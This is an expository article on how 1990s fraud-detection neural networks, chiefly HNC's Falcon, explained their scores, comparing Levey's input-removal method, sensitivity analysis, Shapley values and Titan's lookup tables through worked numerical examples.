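# Explanations and confidence measures for neural networks in card fraud detection in the 1990s

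## How neural networks came to score card transactions

Around 1990, software companies began selling neural networks to banks that issued credit cards. A neural network is a model that computes an output from input values using weights, which are numbers it has learned from past examples. Here the inputs described a card account and its recent purchases, and the output was a fraud score, a number that rises as fraud becomes more likely. The score came without reasons, so a bank employee who saw a high one could not tell from it whether the amount, place or time of a purchase had raised it.

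HNC, a San Diego company, patented methods for identifying the inputs behind a score and measuring confidence in a decision. It built short reasons for scores into Falcon, the fraud-detection system it introduced in September 1992. Most of the evidence about Falcon comes from HNC's patents, company filings and publicity, and the patented designs may differ from what banks ran.

### Card payments and the search for fraud before 1992

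When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal asks for approval. The request goes from the shop's bank through a card network, such as Visa's, to the issuer, the bank or company that gave the customer the card. The issuer's computer checks that the account is open and that the purchase fits within the credit limit, then sends back an approval or a refusal within seconds. This exchange is called authorisation, and the computer has little information to work with. The Falcon patent by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, lists items such as the amount, the date and time, the merchant's type and ZIP code, and the customer's available credit. HNC filed the patent on 8 September 1992, and the US patent office granted it in 1998.

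Since the early 1970s, US law has capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. The card networks' rules divide the rest of the loss between the issuer and the merchant's side. Issuers generally bore the loss when a thief used a card in person and the transaction had been authorised. The trade newsletter The Nilson Report estimated that fraud by merchants alone cost the financial industry $689 million worldwide in 1992, according to *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*, a press release from Visa and HNC that Strickland (1993) forwarded to a mailing list.

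An issuer's oldest defence was to close an account as soon as the customer reported the card lost or stolen. This did not prevent fraud in the hours or days before the report, and in many frauds the customer had no reason to report a card missing. If a thief copied a card, the customer still had the original, and if a new card was stolen in the mail, the customer might not have been expecting it. In such cases the first warning came when the customer read the monthly statement and disputed a charge, by which time the thief might have been using the account for weeks.

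Issuers therefore also looked for suspicious use before anyone complained. HNC's inventors call the usual technique parameter analysis: a programmer picks a few fields in the database and joins them in a simple condition, for instance "flag the account if it shows more than X transactions in 24 hours and more than Y dollars authorised". To show what such rules achieve, HNC Software's *Risk determination and management using predictive modeling and transaction profiles*, a later patent with the same description, supplies two hypothetical settings. With X at 400 and Y at 1,000 the rule might catch 20% of the frauds at a false-positive rate of 200:1; with X at 6 and Y at 2,000 it might catch 8% at 20:1. (The 400 looks like a misprint, since hardly any card, stolen or not, sees 400 transactions in a day. The trade-off is clear enough without it.)

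The detection rate in those figures is the share of all frauds that the system flags. A false positive is a good account that the system flags by mistake, and the ratio 200:1 evidently means 200 false positives for every fraud caught. Suppose an issuer has 100,000 active accounts, and thieves are using 100 of them.

| HNC's hypothetical rule | Frauds caught, of 100 | Good accounts flagged, of 99,900 | Detection rate | Mistakes per fraud caught |
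|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser setting | 20 | 4,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Stricter setting | 8 | 160 | 8% | 20 |

If a fraud analyst, the employee who reviews flagged accounts, needs five minutes for each, the reviews take 335 hours at the looser setting and 14 at the stricter one. Statisticians usually define the false-positive rate differently, as the share of good accounts that the system flags. By that definition the looser setting has a rate of only 4%, even though 200 out of every 201 flagged customers have done nothing wrong. A quoted rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the vendor used.

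HNC objected that threshold rules treat each variable separately. A $900 purchase may be routine for one customer and very unusual for another, but a fixed dollar limit treats both the same way. The inventors also said that a good model needs more variables than such systems could handle, and that programmers had to rewrite the rules whenever thieves changed their habits. HNC was selling a competing system, but its point about fixed limits is sound. The patents don't mention that an analyst could find out why an account was on the list by reading the rule, which was an advantage of the older systems.

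### A network small enough to work by hand

In a feedforward network, the kind HNC used, values move in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of intermediate elements, called hidden units, to the output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a curved function to the sum. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which converts any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. Nobody assigns a meaning to the hidden units' values.

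Take an invented network with two inputs. Let x₁ stand for what the customer has spent today and x₂ for what the same customer usually spends in a day. On both scales 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, which is how Gopinathan and colleagues scaled the inputs of their own network. There are two hidden units, A and B:

A = logistic(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3)

B = logistic(−3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

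score = logistic(4A + 3B − 3)

Now let a customer who usually spends little (x₂ = −1) spend heavily (x₁ = 2). The sum at A is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, which the logistic function turns into 0.993. The sum at B is −6 − 3 − 2 = −11, which gives practically zero. The output unit receives 4 × 0.993 − 3, or 0.97, and the score comes out at 0.73. The same arithmetic for four cases gives this:

| Customer | Spending today | A | B | Score |
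|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light spender (x₂ = −1) | Average (x₁ = 0) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Light spender (x₂ = −1) | Heavy (x₁ = 2) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Heavy spender (x₂ = 2) | Average (x₁ = 0) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Heavy spender (x₂ = 2) | Heavy (x₁ = 2) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The same rise in today's spending lifts the light spender's score from 0.13 to 0.73 and lowers the heavy spender's from 0.49 to 0.17. A banker could defend both changes, since a thief may test a stolen card with a small purchase, and HNC's list of candidate variables includes the number of authorisations of $10 or less. But the effect of spending on the score can't be stated as a single amount. In a weighted sum without hidden units, each input would have a single weight, and anyone could read off its effect.

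The weights above are made up. A real network gets its weights by training on past cases whose outcome the bank knows. Suppose the light spender who spent heavily turns out to have been the genuine customer, buying furniture. The right score was 0, but the network gave 0.726. Backpropagation, the training method that HNC preferred, works out how much each weight contributed to that error and moves each a little in the direction that reduces it. It starts at the output, where the slope of the squared error with respect to the weight on A is 0.726 × 0.726 × 0.274 × 0.993, about 0.14. With a step size of 1, that weight drops from 4 to 3.86. The method then carries the error back through A to the weights on the inputs. Because A is already close to its maximum, changes to these weights barely affect it, so its weight on today's spending moves only from 3 to 2.992. After one round, the score for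 this case is 0.665. Training repeats this many times over many cases until the error stops falling.

HNC's engineers began with more hidden units than they expected to need. They added a penalty to the error that shrank the less useful weights, then deleted the weights that were close to zero. They did this to improve predictions on new cases, since a network with too many weights fits the noise in its training data. Pruning also left fewer connections to trace, although the remaining hidden units still had no defined meaning.

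With two inputs and two hidden units, a reader can work out that A responds to unusually heavy spending and B to unusually light spending. But the patent lists well over two hundred candidate variables, and each hidden unit may combine any number of them. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, HNC's founder, also used to point out that two networks can perform identically with different weights, according to a colleague's recollections in Mind Matters' *The Man Behind the First Billion-Dollar AI Business*. For example, swapping A and B along with their weights leaves every score unchanged. Ten hidden units in one layer can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, and training runs that start from different random weights can also end in solutions that differ by more than a reordering. Titan, who invented another explanation method that looks up reasons from past scores, likewise wrote in *Fast explanations of scored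 observations* that the function from inputs to score is opaque because it is held in the weights.

### Falcon as its patent describes it

Falcon's designers spent much of their effort on the inputs. A single authorisation request gives little indication of fraud, so the system compared it with the customer's history. Gopinathan and colleagues use the current day's transactions, those of the previous seven days, and a profile, which is a single record for each customer that summarises about six months of behaviour. The software uses these to compute what the inventors call fraud-related variables, such as dollars spent today in each group of merchants, the largest single amount approved in the past seven days, and the usual number of approvals on a Sunday. Some variables group ZIP codes by their past fraud rate, and one is meant to detect from a changed ZIP code that the customer has recently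 moved.

A former expert witness for HNC, who had examined its code in a patent dispute, told Mind Matters that the program estimated the distance between purchases by subtracting one ZIP code from another. US ZIP codes rise roughly from east to west (New York has 10001, Chicago 60007, Los Angeles 90001), so the difference is a crude guide to east-west distance but indicates almost nothing about north-south distance. Any reason the program gave that referred to distance would have relied on this rough estimate.

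The profile had to stay current without storing every old purchase. For averages the patent uses the formula

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest month's value

with α at 1/6 for an account that has had a profile for at least six months. A customer whose profile shows $600 of monthly spending, and who spends $1,200 this month, moves to 5/6 of 600 plus 1/6 of 1,200, or $700. For peak values, such as the highest monthly balance, the system keeps the larger of this month's figure and 95% of the old one, so a former peak fades slowly. The inventors wanted anything older than six months to count for almost nothing. Their own α does not quite achieve this: on a long-standing account, (5/6)⁶, about a third of the total weight, still rests on earlier months. "Unusual for this customer" could thus mean unusual against a longer past than the six months which the patent advertises.

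To score a transaction, the program scales the variables, replaces any missing value with that variable's average in the training data, and runs the network. It then compares the score with a preset threshold. The next step depends on which of three versions of the program the issuer runs. For example, a thief might make five purchases in a day, and the second might be the first to score above the threshold.

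- The batch version scores the day's transactions together in the evening. All five purchases go through, and the account is closed to the thief from then on.
- The semi-real-time version scores each purchase immediately after authorising it. The thief gets away with two.
- The real-time version scores the purchase before the issuer answers the merchant, so the issuer can refuse the second purchase itself.

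To make the real-time version fast enough, the inventors kept everything the network needed about a customer in one database record, which the program updated after each transaction. HNC's publicity called Falcon a real-time product from early on, including in the 1993 press release. The patent, however, notes that some installations might have to run in batches because of response times.

The inventors also allowed for a cascade of networks. The first scores every transaction and passes those above a set level to a second network, trained only on such high-scoring cases. The inventors say that the second network ranks suspicious cases more accurately, and that different variables often matter in the two networks. They do not discuss that two nearly identical purchases, one just below the set level and one just above it, could therefore get their reasons from different models.

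Finally, the system tracked its own detection rate and false-positive rate. When performance fell below a chosen standard, it either warned the user that the model needed rebuilding or started rebuilding it automatically. Issuers rarely trained their own networks. HNC Software's *Form 10-K/A-1* (1998), its annual report for 1997, describes contracts of three to seven years under which customers paid according to use and HNC supplied updated models. An issuer's analysts therefore worked with a network that another company had built and periodically replaced, so they had even more need for an explanation of what it was doing.

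### What the analyst saw

The score could go straight to the issuer's authorisation computer, but the patent also provides for an analyst to review suspicious cases. It illustrates five screens, including a system monitor that shows the cutoff score and the number of accounts above it, and a selection screen that lets the analyst pick high-risk transactions from a list.

The transaction analysis screen showed the account details, the fraud score, and explanations derived from reason codes, each standing for a factor said to have driven the score. Below these were two scrolling windows of transactions, one covering today and the past week, the other the past six months. The analyst could therefore check a stated reason, such as a run of cash advances, against the transactions listed. This was a real but limited safeguard against misleading reasons, because the windows showed what the customer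 had done but not whether the network had responded to it.

Another screen gives the customer's telephone numbers, address and the best time to call. In many cases the call would have settled whether there was fraud, regardless of the network's score. On the last screen, the analyst ticks boxes to record the action taken and can add a comment.

The reason codes are optional in the patent, which allows any technique that tracks the most important inputs. Its preferred technique, which HNC employee Curt Levey had devised earlier, measures how the output changes when the program treats a known input as unknown.

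### HNC, its rivals and Curt Levey

Hecht-Nielsen founded HNC in 1986. HNC's chief executive, John Mutch, said in a conference talk in May 2002 (transcript in Fair, Isaac 2002) that Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow had become interested in the technology at the engineering company TRW, and had started out with about $500,000 from Simon Ramo, one of TRW's founders. By 1990 HNC was marketing KnowledgeNet, a product that combined a neural network with the functions of an expert system. An expert system is a program that reasons from if-then rules written by people, and it can usually explain its conclusions by listing the rules it applied. KnowledgeNet was meant to give a neural network some of that ability.

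HNC turned to fraud later. According to Mutch, the company "stumbled upon the idea" in 1992. In its annual report, HNC called Falcon its first predictive product. In August 1993, Visa agreed to develop a second score with HNC, for merchant risk, which HNC would feed into Falcon. By the end of 1997, HNC had 706 employees and sold software to insurers and retailers as well as banks. It told investors that installation typically took two to six months. Four years later, however, Mutch reported that customers of the fraud product were pleased with the results but had needed two years to get the system running and tuned.

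HNC's main rival in card fraud was Nestor, of Providence, Rhode Island, whose system Prism also used a neural network. American Banker's *Nestor offers pattern recognition software for fighting card fraud* describes Prism as a combination of network, statistical analysis and rules, and reports that HNC had led the commercial use of neural networks in the card industry. Nestor disputed HNC's priority. It sued when the patent office granted HNC's fraud patent in 1998. According to Tech Monitor, Nestor claimed that Falcon infringed its 1988 patent and that Nestor had been selling Prism since 1989. American Banker called Prism new in an article that must be later than 1989, so the early product may have been a different version. Nestor also brought antitrust claims, which American Banker's *Rival charges HNC with monopoly in the anti fraud software market* summarises as a charge that HNC had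 a stranglehold on the market. HNC's annual report names IBM, Visa, Neuralware and the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac among its other competitors across financial services.

Fair, Isaac ended its rivalry with HNC Software by buying the company. The two announced a merger on 29 April 2002, and Fair, Isaac (2002) reported its completion on 5 August. KDnuggets' *Fair, Isaac and HNC Software Are Merging* (2002) values the agreement at $810 million.

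Falcon was widely used by late 2001, if the company's figures are right. CU Times reported at the time that HNC's products helped to screen 85% of all US credit card transactions, but gave no source for the figure. In the same article, HNC's head of public relations credited Falcon with protecting more than 400 million accounts and 65% of transactions worldwide. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first covers all of HNC's products in the US and the second covers only Falcon, worldwide. Neither shows how many issuers had reason codes switched on, or how many analysts read them.

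Levey began this work before Falcon existed. He had studied computer science at Brown University, with an interest in artificial intelligence and cognitive science, and he worked at HNC as a staff scientist for five years before leaving the field for Harvard Law School. His European patent application, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992), claims priority from a US filing of 27 July 1990, more than two years before the Falcon patent. It therefore described a general method for trained networks, which HNC later applied to fraud.

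SXSW's *Curt Levey*, a biography for a conference at which he spoke, says that his invention became a key part of Falcon and helped to overcome the "black box" reputation that was holding back the use of neural networks in industry. The conference notes that participants supply these descriptions themselves. The Falcon patent supports the first claim, because its inventors adopt Levey's technique by name, though they leave its use optional for issuers. The second claim is about why banks bought the system, and the biography offers only Levey's word for it. The biography also says that Falcon "today" protects about 65% of card transactions worldwide, the same figure that HNC's spokesman gave in 2001.

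## Measuring how much each input contributed to a decision

Levey aimed to explain a network's outputs one at a time, by listing inputs with a number beside each. The number is the input's contribution, which is how much the output changes when the program treats that one known input as unknown. The list describes the network's arithmetic, so it can be exact even when the score is wrong, as the score was for the genuine customer who was buying furniture.

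### Changing an input slightly

A simpler method, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis, is to change an input slightly and see how the output changes. Klimasauskas, the founder of HNC's competitor NeuralWare, explained it in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, published in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal in April 1991.

His program adds a small amount to one input and recomputes the output, then subtracts the same amount from the original value and recomputes again. It divides the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input, and repeats this for every input. In his hypothetical example, a network scores credit applications and refuses any below 0.5, and one applicant scores 0.30.

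| Change to the application | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owns home instead of renting | 0.31 | +0.01 |

Klimasauskas identifies low income as the main reason for the refusal, since a 10% rise would be enough for approval. High expenses are a secondary reason, and he guesses that cutting them by 20 to 30% might also be enough. Raising an input can change the output by a different amount than lowering it. In this case, a rise in income adds twice as much to the output as a fall subtracts. His program averages the two effects, so it would predict an output of 0.525 after a 10% rise in income instead of 0.60. He suggests reporting the two effects separately.

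Klimasauskas also tested the method on data where he knew the answer. He trained a network with three inputs on data in which the output switched sharply between 0 and 1, and only one input changed at each switch. The third input was more or less random. The sensitivities were highest near the switches, as he expected, but the output there responded to all the inputs. He attributes this to backpropagation, which builds a sharp boundary from overlapping humps and leaves it lumpy. The sensitivities described the network correctly, but a user who had only the sensitivities could not have known that the network itself represented the data slightly wrongly.

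Far from a decision boundary, a small change to an input may not change the output. This is a problem in fraud work because analysts concentrate on accounts with high scores. In the earlier two-input network, the light spender who spent heavily scored 0.726. Raising or lowering today's spending by a fifth of a standard deviation changes the score only to 0.728 or 0.721, because hidden unit A is already near its maximum. Yet with average spending, the same customer would have scored 0.13. Klimasauskas knew of the problem and advised enlarging the change until the output moved. A large enough change amounts to replacing the value altogether, as Levey did.

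In his European application, filed about three months after Klimasauskas's article appeared, Levey himself objected to sensitivity analysis only because every change requires another full run of the network. *Neural network having expert system functionality* (Levey, 1995), the US patent, repeats the objection and lists the article among its references. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Levey's shortcut works for a change of any size to an input and would have sped up Klimasauskas's program just as well. The two methods differ more in what they measure. Sensitivity analysis gives the effect of a slightly different value, while Levey's method gives the effect of not having the value at all.

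### Treating an input as unknown

Levey calls his procedure Decision Explanation. For a network with a single yes-or-no output, it runs as follows:

1. The program runs the network on the case and compares the output with the decision threshold.
2. It takes one known input and puts a baseline value in its place, leaving the other inputs as they are.
3. It computes the new output. If the original output was above the threshold, the contribution is the original output minus the new one. If it was below, the contribution is the new output minus the original one.
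4. It restores the input and does the same with the next one, until it has covered every known input.
5. It multiplies all the contributions by a constant chosen so that the largest, ignoring signs, becomes 100.
6. It sorts the inputs into those that support the decision, those that weaken it, and those whose contributions fall below a significance threshold set by the user.

The baseline value for a numerical input is typically its average. A yes-or-no input enters the network as 1 or −1, and its baseline is usually 0. When an input has several categories, the network has a separate input for each one. With four regions of the country, for example, the customer's own region is set to 1 and the other three to −1. If the region is unknown, all four are set to 0.

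With a threshold of 0.5, the light spender in the earlier example has a score of 0.726. Both inputs have an average of 0. If today's spending is unknown, the score falls to 0.130, so that input contributes 0.596. If the customer's usual spending is unknown, the score falls only to 0.692, a contribution of 0.033. The scaled contributions are 100 and 5.6, so at a significance threshold of 20 the program would list today's spending as the only reason.

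The customer who usually spends heavily and does so today scores 0.17 and passes as legitimate. The score would be 0.49 if today's spending were unknown and 0.69 if usual spending were unknown, so today's spending contributes 0.31 and usual spending 0.52. Levey considers it a merit of the method that an input's contribution depends on the rest of the case.

Both contributions are positive for both customers because a positive sign means that an input supports the decision, not that it raises the score. If the issuer lowered the threshold to 0.1, the heavy spender's 0.17 would be above it and the program would flag the account. Both contributions would then turn negative, although neither the customer nor the network had changed, and the program would list no factor in favour of flagging the account.

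Levey's shortcut makes the calculation cheap. After the first run, the program keeps the sum that each hidden unit received. If an input changes from v to v′, the sum at a hidden unit changes by

(v′ − v) × the weight from that input to the hidden unit

and the other inputs' shares stay as they were. When the light spender's spending today goes from 2 to 0, the sum at A goes from 5 to 5 + (0 − 2) × 3, or −1. The sum at B goes from −11 to −11 + (0 − 2) × (−3), or −5. The logistic function turns these into 0.27 and 0.01, and the output unit gives 0.13, exactly as a full run would.

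Levey calls this the partial weights method. His example network has 13 inputs, three hidden units and one output, so a full run uses 13 × 3 + 3 = 42 weights. Calculating one input's contribution uses only six, three from the input to the hidden units and three from the hidden units to the output. For an applicant with 11 known inputs, the whole explanation uses 66 weights, instead of the 462 needed for 11 full runs. In any fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, explaining every input takes less computation than two extra full runs. The saving shrinks with more hidden layers, which Gopinathan and colleagues describe as typical, because a change in one input then spreads through all the connections between those layers.

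### An approved loan

HNC built the method into its earlier product KnowledgeNet. Levey's worked example concerns a personal loan. Its network had learned from past applicants, some of whom had defaulted. The applicant in the example is 40 years old, has lived at the same address for 23 years and has no overdue payments. Two of the 13 inputs are missing: the number of retail accounts and the time in the present job. The network approved the loan, and the applicant in fact repaid it. With the significance threshold at 20, the explanation was this:

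| Input | Value | Scaled contribution | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened in the last 18 months | 0 | 100.0 | Supporting |
| Accounts now 30 or more days overdue | 0 | 49.8 | Supporting |
| Share of accounts ever 60 or more days overdue | 0% | 34.9 | Supporting |
| Accounts ever 90 or more days overdue | 0 | 24.0 | Supporting |
| Bank cards listed as references | 1 | 18.8 | Insignificant |
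| Months at current address | 276 | 13.6 | Insignificant |
| Derogatory public records | 0 | 5.3 | Insignificant |
| Age | 40 | 5.1 | Insignificant |
| Accounts currently open | 1 | −1.2 | Insignificant |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 2 | −6.7 | Insignificant |
| Months in the credit agency's file | 25 | −49.7 | Weakening |

A loan officer could understand most of this. The applicant hasn't been borrowing elsewhere and pays on time, but has a short credit history. The sign on the last line is useful because ranking the inputs only by the size of their contributions would have put the short history among the top reasons without showing that it counted against approval.

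A scaled value of 100 means only that no other input had a larger effect. Levey prints no unscaled figures, so a loan officer couldn't tell from the table whether the application would still have been approved without the information about new accounts. Readers also can't compare the 100 in this case with the 100 in another, where the largest change might be a hundred times smaller. Levey notes that lenders have to explain refusals, but his example explains an approval.

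Gopinathan and colleagues prefer Levey's technique for Falcon's reason codes, but they refer to his whole application, which also explains decisions through output bounds, the limits within which the output must lie whatever the unknown inputs are. Decision Explanation fits their purpose better than output bounds, since they want codes for the inputs that matter most to the score. They discuss reason codes only briefly and don't say how many an analyst would see or how the program reduces a long list of contributions to a few sentences. These omissions matter because many of Falcon's variables overlap. Dollars spent today and the largest amount in the past week, for instance, will often rise together.

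### Two warning signs that overlap

Suppose a fraud score ranges from 0 to 1,000 and an account shows both a run of cash advances and purchases in a distant ZIP code. With neither warning sign, the account would score 100. With either one alone it would score 880, and with both it scores 900.

Levey's method removes one sign of fraud at a time. Removing the cash advances lowers the score from 900 to 880, so their contribution is 20. The distant purchases also contribute 20. Together, however, the two signs account for 800 of the 900 points. Each contribution looks small because the other sign is still present when the program measures it. Scaling then turns both contributions into 100, so the analyst sees two apparently strong reasons. That impression is roughly right here, but only because no other input has a larger contribution.

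Suppose the hour of the purchase also matters a little, and treating it as unknown lowers the score from 900 to 790. Its contribution of 110 is the largest of the three, so it is rescaled to 100, and the cash advances and the distant purchases drop to 18 each. At the threshold of 20 that Levey used for the loan, both are classed as insignificant, and the analyst learns only that the purchase came at an unusual hour.

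Another way to divide the 800 points comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The members join one at a time, each is credited with the increase in proceeds when they join, and the rule averages each member's credits over every possible order. Two warning signs can be added in two orders. If the cash advances are added first, they raise the score from 100 to 880, a credit of 780 points. If they are added second, they raise it from 880 to 900, a credit of 20. The average, 400, is their Shapley value. The distant purchases also have a Shapley value of 400, so the two values add up to 800.

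Levey's contribution is what an input gets when it joins last. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which it joins earlier, before the other sign has made it redundant. Two further invented pairs of signs show what each method captures:

| How the two signs combine | Neither | Either one | Both | Levey's contribution of each | After scaling | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
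| They overlap | 100 | 880 | 900 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| They add up | 100 | 500 | 900 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| They count only together | 100 | 100 | 900 | 800 | 100 | 400 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, although an analyst might act differently in each. If a phone call confirms that the distant purchases were legitimate, the score stays at 880 in the top row but falls to 100 in the bottom row. Levey's unscaled contributions show this difference. They are a misleading measure of the importance of overlapping signs, but they correctly show how the score would change if one sign were removed. Scaling them, his final step, discards this information. The program could have kept it by printing the unscaled contributions beside the change in score from removing both signs at once.

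Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For the loan applicant's 11 known inputs, Levey's method needs 12 outputs, one for the case itself and one for each input. Exact Shapley values need an output for every combination of known and unknown inputs, or 2,048 in total. With 200 inputs, the number of combinations has 61 digits. No computer can go through them all, so a program has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample or use the model's structure to calculate them.

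### What to put in place of an unknown value

Every contribution is a comparison with a baseline value, so changing the baseline can reverse the order of the reasons even when the customer, the network and the score stay the same. The light spender's usual spending contributed only 0.03 because an average customer who spent as heavily would also have looked suspicious. If the program compares this customer with a habitual heavy spender instead, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.17. Usual spending then contributes 0.55, and its scaled contribution rises from 5.6 to 93.

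An input that already has its average value always gets a contribution of zero. If the issuer flags accounts above 0.4, the heavy spender who spends only an average amount today is flagged with a score of 0.49. The score is high because today's purchases are unusually small for this customer, as they might be if a thief were testing the card. But replacing today's spending with the average changes nothing, so the method identifies only the customer's usually high spending as a reason, which an analyst would be unlikely to see as a sign of fraud.

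Falcon takes the average from its training data, which Gopinathan and colleagues chose to contain roughly ten good accounts for every fraudulent one, a far higher proportion of fraud than an issuer meets in practice. Suppose thieves make three cash advances a day on average and genuine customers make 0.1. The average in the training data would be about 0.36, but among real accounts it would be about 0.10 if one account in a thousand were fraudulent. The baseline customer is therefore already somewhat suspicious, and a thief's cash advances seem to contribute less than they would if compared with an ordinary customer's.

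Replacing one input at a time can also produce impossible cases, as it does in Levey's example. None of the applicant's accounts had ever been 60 days overdue, so none could have been 90 days overdue. When the program treats the 90-day count as unknown, it substitutes the average count, which is above zero unless nobody in the data had ever paid that late. This creates an applicant with accounts that were 90 days late but never 60 days late. The training examples included no such applicant, and nothing in the training ensured a sensible output for one. Levey's figure of 24.0 for this input, just enough to count as significant, comes from that comparison. In fraud detection, the same problem would arise if an account with $2,400 of purchases today were given a transaction count near zero.

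The program could instead draw the replacement from real applicants who match on the other inputs. The 90-day count would then stay at zero and contribute nothing. But if two inputs nearly always agree and the network uses only one of them, matching applicants will have almost the same value for the one it uses. That input's contribution will then be close to zero even though the score depends on it. The better replacement depends on whether the user wants to know how the network computes its score or what information the input adds to the others.

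Titan's method of looking up reasons from past scores avoids the problem of impossible cases by not rescoring altered ones at all.

### The same calculation in later research

Removing part of the input and measuring the drop in the output, now called occlusion, became a standard technique for image networks more than twenty years after Levey's first filing. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the network's output for the correct label fell at each position. This is Levey's calculation with a patch of the picture as the input and grey as the baseline value, and it has the same weakness. If a picture shows two dogs, covering one may leave the output for "dog" almost unchanged.

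Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is closer to sensitivity analysis. The program moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. It measures the output's sensitivity to each input at many points along the way, averages the sensitivities for each input, and multiplies each average by that input's total change. This largely solves the problem that small changes barely affect a score that is already high, because the path also passes through the region where the score was still rising. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

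Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP and introduced faster ways to estimate them. They showed that several existing methods, including LIME, have the same additive form. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered versions of a case. SHAP still has to replace absent inputs with other values, usually taken from a background set of real cases. The user chooses this set, so the results still depend on a choice of baseline, though a less visible one.

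The patent classification now lists Levey's US patent under "Explainable artificial intelligence", a term few people used when he wrote the patent. His work resembles later research in that field, but the label is not evidence that later researchers drew on it.

These methods can disagree even about whether an input raises or lowers the score. These results are for the heavy spender who spends heavily, whose score is 0.17. Every baseline is the average customer, who scores 0.08. Levey's contributions are shown as effects on the score, so a minus sign means a lower score.

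| Method | Today's spending | Usual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per standard deviation | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Levey's contribution | −0.31 | −0.52 |
| Shapley value | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.10 | 0.00 |

Each figure is calculated correctly. The score would rise if this customer spent slightly more today, as the sensitivity indicates. It would have risen much further, to 0.49, if the customer had spent an average amount, and Levey's figure reflects that rise. The Shapley value is positive because it averages Levey's comparison with another that leaves out the information that the customer is a heavy spender, so that today's spending raises the score. An analyst who asks whether today's purchases made this account look more or less suspicious could get either answer, depending on which method the vendor had installed.

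Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that unrealistic inputs can be used to deceive explanation methods. They built models that discriminated by a sensitive attribute such as race when scoring real people, but used a harmless input instead when a case looked like one of the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless input. A vendor could deceive Levey's method in the same way, because a program can easily recognise an impossible applicant, such as one who was 90 days late but never 60 days late.

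In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for many common types of model, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output. They recommend first deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on the cases that answer it. To find out whether an account would still look suspicious without its cash advances, a fraud analyst would set the number of cash advances to zero, adjust any variables that depend on it, and score the account again. Levey's shortcut would have made this quick on the computers of 1991.

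## Reasons looked up from past scores

Hari Titan, another HNC inventor, replaced rescoring with a table. His program looks up how past cases with similar input values scored. It then reports the inputs whose past scores are closest to the new score as the reasons. HNC applied for the patent on 13 February 1996, and the US patent office granted it in April 1998 as *Fast explanations of scored observations*. Fair, Isaac (now FICO) calls the method Reason Reporter and uses it in Falcon.

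### Titan's objections to rescoring

Titan had three objections to replacing one input at a time with its average and scoring the case again, as Levey did.

He thought it took too long. A network with 100 inputs has to score each case 100 more times, and a card system may process tens of thousands of transactions an hour. Titan cites Levey's patent but doesn't mention its shortcut, which removes most of this work in a network with one hidden layer. Even with several hidden layers, an issuer needs reasons only for the transactions it flags. If it flags 1% of them, 100 extra runs for each flagged transaction average one extra run per transaction overall.

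Titan also argued that a comparison with the average treats the network as if it were linear. In a linear model, an input's effect grows in proportion to its distance from the average, so a single comparison describes it completely. A neural network's output can fall and then rise again as an input increases. Purchases of $1 and of $3,000 may both be typical of thieves, while purchases of $60 are not. Levey's figure correctly compares two values but does not describe the rest of the curve.

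His most serious objection is that reasons that depend on fabricated inputs can be highly unreliable if an account is very different from those in the training data. The loan applicant who was 90 days late but never 60 days late is one such case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the same difficulty for Shapley values computed by replacing absent inputs without regard to the known ones.

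### Building and reading the table

Titan's program does most of its work before any new transaction arrives:

1. The network scores a set of past cases, preferably more than 1,000. These can be the cases that trained it.
2. For one input, the program sorts the cases from the highest value to the lowest.
3. It cuts the sorted list into percentile bins, ranges of values that each hold about the same number of cases. The designer sets the maximum number of bins, which is 20 in one version. With 1,000 cases, each bin then holds 50.
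4. It stores the mean score of the cases in each bin, and repeats the procedure for every other input.
5. When a new case arrives, the network computes its score, S. For each input, the program finds the bin that contains the new value and calculates the distance |bin mean − S|.
6. It sorts the inputs from the smallest distance to the largest and displays the reasons attached to the first few.

For a network with 100 inputs, the table holds at most 2,000 means. Explaining a case takes 100 look-ups, without running the network again. The method works with any scoring model because it uses only inputs and scores.

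Cases with the same input value have to share a bin. If 900 of 1,000 past accounts had no cash advances, those 900 form one bin, and the remaining 100 accounts fill at most two more. The program moves tied cases into the higher bin, and if this leaves too few cases in the lowest bin, it merges that bin with its neighbour.

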